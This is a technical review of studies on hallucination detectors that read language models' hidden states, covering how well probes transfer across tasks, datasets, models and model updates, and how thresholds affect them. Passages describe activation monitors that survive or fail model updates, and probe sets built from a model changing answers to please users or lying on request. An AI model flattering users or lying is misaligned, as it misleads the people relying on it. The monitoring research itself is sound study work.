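| Task | Hallucinated answers in the test set | ReDeEP's AUROC |
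|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 123 of 150 | 0.395 |
| Question answering | 52 of 150 | 0.636 |
| Summaries | 51 of 150 | 0.577 |
| All three together | 226 of 450 | 0.732 |

The AUROC for the whole set is higher than for any of its parts. Dubanowska and colleagues suspected that the mix of tasks explained this, and tested a rule that flags every data-to-text answer and passes everything else. It catches 123 of the 226 hallucinations (54%) and wrongly flags 27 of the 224 correct answers (12%). For a yes-or-no score, AUROC equals (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2, which gives 0.712. On the same answers, the semantic entropy probes of Kossen and colleagues scored 0.714, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier 0.704, and a version of ReDeEP that scores chunks of text 0.746, so the rule came within 0.034 of the best of them using only the task type.

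In the whole set, 73% of the pairs that AUROC compares come from two different tasks. If ReDeEP gave each answer the same score in both evaluations, it ranked about 80% of these mixed pairs correctly but only 55% of the pairs within one task. A user who checks only summaries would see roughly 55%.

Internal signals make this shortcut easy to take. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression to recognise data-to-text prompts from the last token's hidden state in Llama-2-7B, and it did so perfectly (AUROC 1.0). Any probe trained on the mixture can therefore learn to recognise the task instead of the hallucination. The problem also appears in Llama-2-13B, where the rule scored 0.809 and the token version of ReDeEP scored 0.818.

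### From RAGTruth to Dolly and SQuAD

ReDeEP has no trained classifier, but it does have settings that someone must tune. Dubanowska and colleagues tuned them on one dataset and tested on another, using Llama-3-8B and a second set of document-based answers called Dolly:

| Tested on | Settings tuned on RAGTruth | Settings tuned on Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.754 | 0.723 |
| Dolly | 0.501 | 0.622 |

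With RAGTruth's settings, ReDeEP ranked Dolly answers no better than chance, so a new threshold could not have fixed the problem. The failure does not show up in recall, which was 87% on Dolly with either group of settings because ReDeEP's threshold is so low (about 0.15) that it flags most answers. The reported figures are consistent with a test set of only 38 hallucinations, though, so part of the drop from 0.622 to 0.501 may be due to chance.

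They also trained four detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, whose questions resemble one of RAGTruth's own tasks. One of the four reads features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a hidden state as a long list of features, few of them active at once. These are the reported AUROCs for Llama-2-7B on SQuAD:

| Detector | Trained on SQuAD | Trained on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
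| Logistic regression | 0.686 | 0.514 |
| Random forest | 0.658 | 0.503 |
| Sparse-autoencoder classifier | 0.668 | 0.485 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | not reported | 0.552 |

Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that such detectors rely on cues specific to a dataset. Their results are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because most of the numbers probably mix poor ranking with a badly placed threshold. For logistic regression and the random forest, the reported AUROC nearly always matches balanced accuracy (the average recall over the two classes), as it does when AUROC is computed from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. In transfer tests between RAGTruth's three tasks, the sparse-autoencoder classifier flagged every answer in six of nine combinations, and each time its AUROC was exactly 0.5000, a value that continuous scores would almost never produce. A detector that flags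 everything may rank answers poorly, or it may only need a higher threshold.

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier does not show this pattern, so its 0.552 is probably a ranking failure. ReDeEP scored 0.516 on SQuAD, but the paper lists the same figure as its ordinary SQuAD result, so the score is weak evidence about transfer. The datasets also label hallucinations differently. People marked them in RAGTruth, while on SQuAD another language model compared each answer with a reference. Some of the loss may come from this difference in what counts as a hallucination.

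The probes in *Grounding Probes*, also trained on RAGTruth, transferred better. They read the hidden states of a separate observer model and scored between 0.84 and 0.94 on the question-answering part of HaluEval, depending on the observer. They scored 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue, which RAGTruth does not contain. But having a task in common with the training data was a poor guide to transfer. Although RAGTruth includes summarisation, the probes did worst on HaluEval's summaries (0.64 to 0.70), scoring 0.10 to 0.17 lower than on RAGTruth's own.

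### The Samsung study's guidelines

Dubanowska and colleagues ask researchers to start from a precise definition of hallucination and then follow five practices:

1. Compare the detector with naive rules based on features of the training set, such as the task type.
2. Compare it with simple linear probes.
3. Train or tune on one dataset and test on another, even if the method has settings but no trained weights.
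4. Check that the detector obeys logic. If it accepts a statement, it should reject the negation.
5. Try to mark the wrong part of an answer, not just the answer as a whole.

Another recommended practice is to report results for each task separately, which would have exposed the RAGTruth problem at once. The second practice is based on the finding that logistic regression scored 0.795 on all of RAGTruth with Llama-2-7B, higher than ReDeEP. That score comes from the best layer, and the paper doesn't describe using separate data to choose that layer, so the lead over ReDeEP may be somewhat overstated. The fourth practice responds to Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier finding that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier performed far worse when the test sentences were simply negated.

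They acknowledge that some methods might transfer between particular datasets or under a narrower definition of hallucination. They recommend pursuing narrower targets, such as whether the model knows a given person or place.

### One truth signal or many?

These results relate to a dispute about how models represent truth. A linear probe separates true answers from false ones with a hyperplane, a flat surface that divides the space of hidden states. If a single hyperplane worked for every task, a user could train a detector once and apply it to any of them.

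Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, first confirmed that a probe trained on one dataset can do poorly on others. A probe trained on Llama-2-7B's hidden states for TruthfulQA classified 82.3% of TruthfulQA answers correctly, but only 54.4% on average across eight other datasets. Asking the model whether the answer was right was 63% accurate on both TruthfulQA and the other datasets.

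They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested on eight datasets covering three other kinds: answering questions from memory, summarizing and completing sentences. The second probe in the table uses the difference between the average true and average false answers as its weights.

| Method | Accuracy, kind of task absent from training | Accuracy, test dataset included in training |
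|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 69.2% | 79.1% |
| Difference of averages | 70.5% | 71.6% |
| Asking the model | 64.8% | 68.7% |

Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added more kinds of task, but 10 examples per dataset did about as well as 800. Ten per dataset is roughly 400 labels in total, so a small labelled set may be enough if the labels come from dozens of sources.

Two features of the study limit it as evidence about a shared truth signal. The probes used a fixed threshold of zero, so the 54.4% may include answers that the probe ranked well but the threshold misclassified. The false answers also were not the model's own mistakes. Some were wrong options from multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4 wrote convincing falsehoods for many datasets. A probe could learn to recognise GPT-4's style across those datasets, and the results would look the same as if it had found a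 universal truth signal.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on models' own answers to each of ten datasets, then tested it on the others. Most pairs of datasets gave an AUROC above 0.5, but two choices favoured transfer. They counted a reversed ranking as a success, by taking the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, and they used the layer and token that worked best on the target dataset. They also compared the probes with a baseline that needs no training, the lowest logit (the raw number behind a token's probability) in the exact answer. The transferred probes seldom beat this baseline, except between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts or common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific notions of truth.

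In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained one probe for each of seven datasets and measured the cosine between each pair of weight vectors. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Most cosines were below 0.5. The exceptions included TriviaQA and Natural Questions, whose probes had a cosine above 0.7 and also transferred well between the two datasets. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59.

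Calling the probes "orthogonal" overstates how different they are. Two random directions in this model's 3,584-dimensional hidden state would typically have a cosine within 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 would be a substantial overlap. A more telling experiment trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh, and performance dropped substantially whichever dataset was held out. A weighted sum of the other six probes did not recover the lost performance, even when Azizian and colleagues fitted the weights to the seventh dataset's own labels. A more flexible detector that routes each answer to one of 16 small networks did not recover it either.

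### A spectrum of truth directions

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both camps are right because a model can hold both general and specific truth directions. They built sets of true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. They added a set in which the model changes its answer to please the user, and another in which the user asks for dishonest statements, so telling the truth counts as lying. The main model was Llama-3.3-70B.

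Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain, and probes trained on any of the five types of truth also worked well on the other four. Those probes failed on the two sets about lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Probes trained on the requested-dishonesty set scored about 0.28 on the five types, well below chance, largely because true statements in that set have the label that false ones have elsewhere.

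Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the domains together, and it did about as well as the best individual probes. Because it had seen labelled examples from every domain it was tested on, this result shows that a general direction exists but not that a user could find it before meeting a new domain. Their other evidence that this direction exists is strong. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the hidden states, and repeated the process. The first direction alone classified between 85% and 100% of statements correctly in each domain. After they removed the shared directions, new probes still worked on their own domain but fell towards chance on the others.

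They also explain why Azizian and colleagues found only a moderate link between cosines and transfer. Hidden states vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and the ordinary cosine counts all directions equally. Their version weights each direction by how much the data vary along it:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)),

where w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Take hidden states with two numbers, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 0.01. The weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they seem nearly opposite. The weighted cosine is 0.998, because the two probes disagree only about a number that barely changes.

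The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is partly expected, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe whose scores closely follow those of a near-perfect probe must also rank examples well. Calculating it requires a probe trained on the new domain, so a user without labels there cannot use it to predict whether an old probe will work.

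The disagreement that matters for choosing a detector is now fairly narrow. A direction can work on every domain in a collection even if it could not have been found from only part of that collection. A detector trained on 41 datasets generalized partially to an unseen kind of task, and one trained on six performed well below a dedicated probe.

### Hallucination neurons in six domains

Some detectors read individual neurons, the units inside a model's feed-forward modules. Earlier research found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons predict hallucinations on trivia questions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested whether neurons chosen in one domain also work in others. The study covered six domains, with 1,000 questions each, and five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each domain and model, it multiplied each neuron's activation by the size of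 its outgoing weights, then trained a logistic regression on these values with a lasso penalty, which kept only a few neurons.

The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. These are the averages over the five models:

| Trained on | Trivia | Law | Finance | Science | Morals | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Law | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
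| Finance | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Morals | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

The gap between the two averages was at least 0.16 in every model. Detectors transferred best between law and science, reaching 0.873 and 0.845 on Mistral-7B. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both subjects need structured reasoning. Both tests are also multiple-choice, which could explain some of the transfer.

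Some individual results fell far below chance. With Nemotron-4B, a classifier using neurons chosen on code scored 0.210 on moral questions. Vaddi and Vaddi read this as evidence that neurons which signal a hallucination in one domain signal a correct answer in another. But the classifier scored only 0.563 on code, so it had hardly learned to detect hallucinations there. A simpler possibility is that it tracked which answer the model gave. The moral and code questions each have two possible answers, and if a model errs mostly in one direction, its choice of answer predicts its mistakes. On another task, the same signal could easily predict the opposite.

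The individual cells are also noisy, with between 26 and 264 test answers each. On Llama-3.1-8B, neurons chosen on trivia did better on moral questions (0.876) than neurons chosen on moral questions (0.805), but that comparison used only 26 test answers. For the same model, the AUROC within finance is 0.890 in the main results but 0.662 in a robustness check (95% interval 0.529 to 0.777). The averages are much more reliable, and they support the conclusion that these classifiers need labels from each domain.

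### Where transfer works

Transfer works better within question answering. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), similar neuron classifiers for Gemma 3 4B, each trained on one of three question-answering datasets, performed above chance on the other two. The one trained on TriviaQA scored 0.868 on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, which was higher than the one trained on BioASQ itself did.

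Transfer also depends on which signal the detector reads. *TriLens* (2026) turns the hidden state at each layer into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last, and uses their entropy. Across four benchmarks, its average AUROC fell from 0.907 on the training benchmark to 0.848 on the others, while that of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, which reads the raw hidden state, fell from 0.778 to 0.678. The smaller drop fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that much of the transfer comes from the model's confidence in its next token, since a detector built on that confidence should lose less on a new dataset.

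Whether a probe transfers can also depend on the prompt. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on one kind of arithmetic statement transferred weakly to factual statements when the model only read them. When the prompt asked the model to judge whether each statement was true, the AUROC rose to 0.96. On harder tasks this instruction did not help, because the hidden states of true and false statements overlapped.

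Sometimes even the threshold transfers to a new dataset. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a probe that predicts, while a model is still reasoning, whether it will reach the right answer, so that the model can stop early. The probe was trained and its threshold set on one mathematics dataset, then both were applied unchanged to another. Performance barely dropped when moving from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to the much harder OlympiadBench, and dropped slightly more in the other direction.

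### When only the threshold moves

To measure how the threshold alone affects a detector's performance, researchers have to keep the scores fixed and vary the threshold. Chandler, Surve and Su (2024) did this in *Detecting Errors through Ensembling Prompts (DEEP)* for five detectors that compare a summary with its source. These detectors read text rather than internal signals, but the threshold problem is the same. They set each detector's threshold in three ways: at the value that worked best on the test data, at the centre of the detector's score range, or at the value that worked best on the other datasets.

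Balanced accuracy was substantially lower with either of the other two ways of setting the threshold than with the first. The scores and their ranking stayed the same, so the threshold accounts for the whole drop. The best threshold for a single detector varied over much of its scale between datasets, even though recent language models had written all the summaries.

Choosing a threshold on the test data inflates accuracy by chance, and part of the drop is only the removal of that inflation. On 300 summaries, half of them wrong, choosing the threshold this way would lift even random scores to about 53.5% accuracy.

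These are the balanced accuracies with thresholds set on the other three datasets. The last row is Chandler and colleagues' own method, which asks GPT-4 five differently worded questions about each summary and combines the yes-or-no replies.

| Detector | AggreFact (news) | HaluEval (news) | MediaSum (interviews) | MeetingBank (meetings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 70.2% | 65.8% | 62.3% | 70.1% |
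| QAFactEval | 62.4% | 52.0% | 54.6% | 57.8% |
| SummaC-ZS | 53.0% | 60.5% | 48.6% | 57.4% |
| SummaC-Conv | 50.9% | 58.7% | 53.3% | 45.2% |
| QuestEval | 51.3% | 55.4% | 53.7% | 50.8% |
| Five GPT-4 prompts | 71.9% | 74.1% | 66.3% | 79.4% |

Four of the five older detectors were close to guessing on at least two of the datasets. Chandler and colleagues do not report AUROC, so some of those detectors may also rank badly. Their own method avoids tuning a threshold on the test data, but it has a similar weakness. For each dataset, the last row gives the result for whichever of 16 ways of combining the replies did best on the test data.

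They suggest that the best threshold may move because the summaries are longer, a different share of them are wrong, or the errors are of different kinds. The share of wrong summaries cannot be the direct cause. Balanced accuracy gives correct and wrong summaries equal weight, so its best threshold doesn't change when only that share does. The share does affect the best threshold for F1, as in HalluScan. Length is a plausible cause because most of these detectors average their scores over sentences, so one wrong sentence moves the average less in a ten-sentence summary than in a three-sentence one.

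Conformal thresholds have the same problem on an unseen task. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six datasets, tested them on the seventh, and aimed to accept at most 30% of wrong answers. The table shows averages over the test datasets. Its middle column gives the level that a fifth of the tests exceeded.

| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Correct answers accepted |
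|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The ordinary conformal threshold met the limit on average but missed it by a wide margin on some datasets. The multi-task version met it more reliably by rejecting three-quarters of the correct answers. In every row the detector accepted more correct answers than wrong ones, so its ranking still partly worked, but a cautious threshold cannot restore the ranking quality the probe lost.

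### What would settle the matter

No study has combined all the features needed to tell whether models have one truth signal across tasks or separate ones. Liu and colleagues trained on the widest range of tasks, but they used false answers that the model hadn't generated and reported accuracy at a fixed threshold. Azizian and colleagues used the model's own answers, but only seven datasets. Orgad and colleagues compared the performance of transferred detectors with that of token probabilities, but they trained on one dataset at a time.

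A better experiment would collect one model's own answers to 40 or more datasets, label them all by the same rules, and group the datasets by kind of task. Researchers would hold out one kind of task, train on 1, 5, 10 and then all of the others, and choose the layer from the training tasks alone. On the held-out task they would report:

- the AUROC of the transferred probe, calculated from its scores and separately for each dataset
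- the AUROC of a probe trained on the held-out task
- the AUROC of the token probabilities, which need no training
- the balanced accuracy with the old threshold, and again with a threshold set on 100 labelled answers from the held-out task.

With 1,000 test answers per dataset, half of them hallucinations, an AUROC near 0.7 would have a standard error of about 0.016, small enough to detect a difference of about 0.05. If the transferred probe kept getting closer to the dedicated probe as training tasks were added, and outperformed the token probabilities, users could expect to train one probe on a broad collection of tasks. If it levelled off near the token probabilities, each new kind of task would need its own labels for training. If its AUROC held up but its balanced accuracy recovered only with the new threshold, the 100 labels used to set that threshold would be enough.

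## Does a detector tuned on one model work on another?

Copying a probe's weights and threshold to a new model nearly always fails. Training a new probe by the same method often works, but it requires labelling the new model's answers. Running the new model's text through the old model and its probe also often works, but it takes more computation because both models must run.

### Why copied weights fail

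A probe's weights often do not fit another model because hidden states differ in length, with 2,048 numbers in Qwen2.5-3B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Even when the lengths match, each model has its own coordinates. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and one model put hallucinations near (1, 0) and correct answers near (−1, 0). A probe with weights (1, 0) would separate them. A second model might hold the same information in its other number, with hallucinations near (0, 1) and correct answers near (0, −1). The dot product of the probe's weights and the hidden state would then be near 0 for every answer, so the probe could not reliably separate them.

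Real models of equal width behave much like this. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and number of layers, and the probes performed at chance. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, trained three kinds of detector on each of three models with 8 billion parameters. Each detector did well on the model it was trained on but performed close to chance on the other two.

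The best layer differs too. In Aiersilan's tests, it was between 13 and 18 of 32 in Llama and Mistral but between 19 and 25 of 28 in Qwen. Even a probe that still ranked answers well would probably need a new threshold. The worked example at the start had a dot product of 0.8 and a bias of −0.5, for a score of 0.57. If the new model's hidden states pointed the same way but were twice as long, the score would be 0.75, and a detector with a threshold of 0.6 would now flag an answer it had previously passed.

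### CHORD and unseen model families

In the two-number example, the coordinates differ between the models, but in both, hallucinations sit close together and far from correct answers. Deng and colleagues looked for this kind of similarity in real models. For each of 5,000 answers, they found the ten most similar answers in each model. Two models shared 3% to 11% of these neighbours when the comparison used raw hidden states, and 17% to 30% when it used features built from distances between an answer's tokens. Chance would give about 0.2%.

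Their detector, CHORD, learns from such relations:

1. Stretch every hidden state to a common length by spacing out its numbers and filling the gaps with zeros.
2. Select some layers and answer tokens, and cut each hidden state into equal blocks. Each combination of layer, token and block becomes a point in a network.
3. Describe each pair of points by their separation in layer, token and block, and by how similar their contents are.
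4. Combine the points into one score with a small attention network that uses these descriptions.

During training, the procedure repeatedly sets one source model aside and favours changes that also help on that model.

Deng and colleagues used eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks covering questions, mathematics, code and tool calls. In the main test they trained on two families and tested on the third. In another they kept the model the same, trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh. These are the average AUROCs:

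| Detector | New model family | Same model, new benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| CHORD | 0.804 | 0.780 |
| InterrogateLLM (no training) | 0.715 | 0.715 |
| Four ordinary trained detectors | 0.498–0.518 | 0.637–0.680 |

The four ordinary detectors, which include Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and the probes of Kossen and colleagues, kept some skill on a new benchmark but lost nearly all of it on a new model family. In both tests they did worse than a method that needs no training. Differences in how models arrange their hidden states cannot fully explain the loss across families, because one of the four, LapEigvals, uses eigenvalues of the attention network and still scored 0.498 on new families. A signal can also change direction between models, as Noël's Fiedler value did between GPT-2 and newer models.

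CHORD's lead depends on both its relation-aware attention and its training scheme, which sets models aside. Without the attention, its average on new families fell to 0.708. Without the training scheme, it fell to 0.727, about level with InterrogateLLM.

The 0.804 may also overstate how well the detector transfers to a new model family. The unseen family answers questions from the same seven benchmarks that supplied the training data, and if particular questions recur, a detector can learn which ones models tend to get wrong. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) calls this public information, because it is available to any model that processes the question, as opposed to private information such as whether the answering model retrieved the fact successfully. The 0.780 is less likely to be inflated this way because the benchmark was new. But the model wasn't, and Deng and colleagues warn that their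 results do not cover an unseen model and an unseen benchmark together. Someone downloading a ready-made detector would face that combination.

### Describing answers by their distance to shared examples

Bakker and Louizos tested that combination on a smaller scale. They choose a few hundred examples, called anchors, and run them through every model. Each new example is then a list of its angles to the anchors,

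angle = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)),

where u and v are the hidden states of the example and the anchor, joined end to end across all the layers. With 300 anchors, every model yields 300 numbers in the same order, and there is no layer to choose. A probe trained on one model can run on another after a single unlabelled pass over the anchors.

In their closest test to hallucination detection, a probe uses the first 128 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem to predict whether the final answer will be right. An ordinary probe trained on the target model had an AUROC of 0.779, and an anchored probe trained on it had 0.818. An anchored probe from another model averaged 0.752, or 0.780 when the researchers picked the source probe that transferred best among the other labelled models. When they also changed the dataset, from competition problems to the school problems of GSM8K, the transferred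 probe scored 0.705 and an ordinary probe that stayed on its own model scored 0.630.

The method fails on some models, though. On GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred mathematics probe scored 0.524, while a probe trained on that model scored 0.785. On a two-choice version of TruthfulQA, where the probe predicts the correct option, probes from every other model performed near chance on Llama-3.2-3B. Without labels from the new model, a user could not tell that the transfer had failed, and Bakker and Louizos leave predicting such failures to future work. They also found that transfer reduced the share of positives caught at a 10% false-positive rate more than it reduced AUROC, which makes it less likely that a threshold tuned on one model will work on another.

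*ActMap* (2026), a detector that compresses hidden states from the whole network into a fixed-size map, does very well on the task and model it was built for, but its decision boundaries did not align across tasks, models or model sizes. The fixed size lets a probe run on another model, but it does not make the scores comparable between models.

### One model reading another's text

The coordinates are not a problem when the probe stays on its own model and only the text changes. Obeso and colleagues tested this case with hallucinated entities, such as names, dates and citations, in long answers. They prompted five models for answers full of specific details on subjects such as biographies and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then marked each entity and judged whether it was supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. They counted the last two as hallucinated and gave each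 token the label of its entity.

These labels are quite noisy. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the pipeline caught 729 of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

They trained a linear probe and a LoRA probe for each model. The LoRA probe adds low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices, to the layers below the probe, so training adjusts the hidden states as well as the probe's weights. For Llama-3.3-70B on long answers, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.714, the linear probe 0.867 and the LoRA probe 0.905. At a 10% false-positive rate, the linear probe caught 65% of the hallucinated entities and the LoRA probe caught 72%. Adapters can change what the model writes, but that doesn't matter when the model is used only to read text.

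Repeating the recipe worked well. With 2,000 labelled answers from each of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, LoRA probes reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.90.

In the cross-model test, each of the five models' LoRA probes scored text generated by all five models. AUROCs on another model's text were usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on a model's own text. Probes on larger models did better regardless of which model generated the text, and every probe did worse on text from larger models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a large model's text includes true facts that a small model hasn't learned, so the small model's probe can't confirm them. They also note that the probes on larger models had more adapter parameters, which may explain part of their advantage.

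Labels also carried over between models. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's annotated answers as when trained on Mistral's own, with differences within 0.02. A team with a new model could therefore run existing annotated text through it to get hidden states and train a probe on those. The team would still need some of the new model's own answers to set the threshold and test the probe.

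The source of the signal is less certain from the grid. The probes clearly don't depend much on whether the model reading the text also wrote it. They may draw on knowledge of the facts, or on surface features such as very specific claims about obscure subjects. Claude labelled all the text under instructions to be sceptical of exactly those claims, so any bias in its labels would carry over from one model to the next along with the real signal.

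Reader size mattered much less in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026), where seven models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters read answers from RAGTruth and had AUROCs within 2.3 points of each other. A small reader may be enough because RAGTruth supplies the source document, so the reader can check an answer without already knowing the facts. The mix of tasks could also help all seven models equally, since flagging every data-to-text answer already scored 0.712 on one part of the dataset.

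### Can an outside reader beat the writer?

Gupta and Buscaldi argue that an outside model can locate errors better than the model that made them. They report AUPRC because the tokens where hallucinations begin are rare. When Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) processed text generated by SmolLM2 (1.7 billion), the AUPRC was 0.471. SmolLM2's own hidden states gave 0.362, or 0.380 with randomly chosen layers.

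Gemma 2 is the more capable model, which could explain its lead. To test this, the researchers reversed the roles and had the small SmolLM2 read text by Mistral-7B. These are the AUPRCs for five classifiers trained on each model's hidden states. Random scores would give 0.005.

| Classifier | Mistral reads its own text | SmolLM2 reads Mistral's text |
|---|---|---|
| Each token separately | 0.172 | 0.130 |
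| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network with CRF | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| Recurrent network with attention and CRF | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with CRF | 0.043 | 0.079 |

The outside reader did better than the writer only with a conditional random field (CRF), which chooses the labels for a whole sequence together and so can't mark a hallucination as continuing before it has begun. Its best result was 0.021 above the writer's best. The test set contains just 57 tokens where a hallucination begins, so the usual approximation puts the standard error of each figure near 0.05. Gupta and Buscaldi used one random seed and call the evidence preliminary. Like the entity grid, their result shows that an outside reader can do about as well as the writer, but it doesn't establish that an outside reader is better.

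### Tool-call errors on seven models

The best type of detector might also change from model to model, which is another reason to distrust a result from one model. Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) compared detectors on seven models in *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?*, a workshop paper with authors at Amazon Web Services, Devoteam and OpenAI. They used 750 to 1,000 tool calls per model and counted a call as hallucinated if it didn't match the correct one. They split the calls 70/15/15 into training, validation and test sets, keeping calls with the same correct answer in the same set.

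They describe this as keeping templates apart, but they group examples only by a hash of the correct call, a code computed from its exact text. Otherwise identical transfers of $500 and $600 would have different hashes, so near-copies could still land on both sides of the split.

The hidden-state probe reads the function name, the arguments and the closing token at eight layers. The other two detectors use five measures of the attention network, including the Fiedler value. One gives a set of decision trees every measure at every layer, and the other summarises how each measure changes with depth. These are the test AUROCs:

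| Model | Hidden states | Attention, every layer | Attention, summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.922 | 0.918 | 0.856 |
| Gemma 4 2B | 0.967 | 0.918 | 0.894 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.947 | 0.957 | 0.896 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.905 |
| Phi-4 Mini (3.8B) | 0.969 | 0.924 | 0.432 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.848 | 0.870 | 0.888 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.882 | 0.917 | 0.907 |

Noël and colleagues conclude that the best detector depends on model size. They recommend the layer-by-layer attention detector for models with up to 3 billion parameters or at least 14 billion, and the summarised one at 8 billion. The table doesn't support a rule that precise. The hidden-state detector came first on three of the four models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. Each test set has only about 110 to 150 calls, and the 95% intervals of the best two detectors overlap on every model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the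 intervals are 0.831 to 0.935 for the summarised detector and 0.811 to 0.922 for the layer-by-layer one.

The order changed when Noël and colleagues repeated the comparison within the Llama family, using about 437 calls per model and giving every detector only eight layers. The hidden-state probe on Llama-3.1-8B moved from last place to first, and its score rose from 0.848 to 0.916. They attribute the difference to the smaller sample. The increase of 0.068 is larger than the 0.040 gap between first and last place in the original comparison.

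The only large failure was the summarised detector on Phi-4 Mini. Noël and colleagues attribute it to grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share some of their computations. But they also state that the three Llama models use it, and the detector scored 0.856 to 0.896 on those. A user who had tested the detector only on Llama would have expected it to work on Phi-4 Mini. The hidden-state probe and the layer-by-layer detector were both within 0.05 of the best result on every model, so either would be a reasonable starting point.

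### What one model's result can support

A careful test on one model supports a claim about that model, for the kind of question and labels tested. It also gives some reason to think that the same method will work on a similar model if the detector is retrained. It is a poor guide to the score to expect, since the hidden-state method for tool calls scored between 0.848 and 0.969 across seven models. It can't determine the best layer, the direction of an attention measure or the threshold for another model.

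Showing that one type of detector is better than another takes several models and enough test answers on each. A test on seven models with about 130 calls each was too small to distinguish detectors whose scores differed by 0.04. *PARALLAX* compares detectors on twelve models. Tests of transfer should also include a method that needs no training, because several trained detectors that scored well on their own model did worse than such a method on another model.

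### After an update or compression

A model can also change while keeping its name. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze the probes, and scored them again after each of twelve kinds of model update. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes requests, private information and refusals, not hallucinations. Duan counted an AUROC drop of at least 0.05 as big.

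| Update | Big drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization (storing weights with fewer bits) | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning a quantized model (QLoRA) | 54% | 14% |

Fine-tuning mostly moved the signal without destroying it, since probes retrained on the updated models recovered about 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels, by running the same prompts through the old and new versions, fitting a matrix that maps the new hidden states back to the old ones, and applying the old probe to the result. All 111 cases that needed repair passed a lenient test for success (recovering half the lost AUROC or reaching 0.70), and the probes for harmful requests and private information returned almost exactly to their original AUROCs.

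Hallucination probes may be harder to keep working after a model update than Duan's probes, which mostly read prompts. A prompt's label stays the same when the model changes, but an updated model writes different answers and makes different mistakes. In a small check on probes that read the model's responses, AUROC fell by 0.082, compared with 0.030 for prompts. AUROC can also understate the loss in detection at a strict threshold. For high-stakes requests, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014 across all updates, but the share caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by about 12 points. The 12-point figure is noisy because a 1% rate in test sets of this size allows only one or two false alarms.

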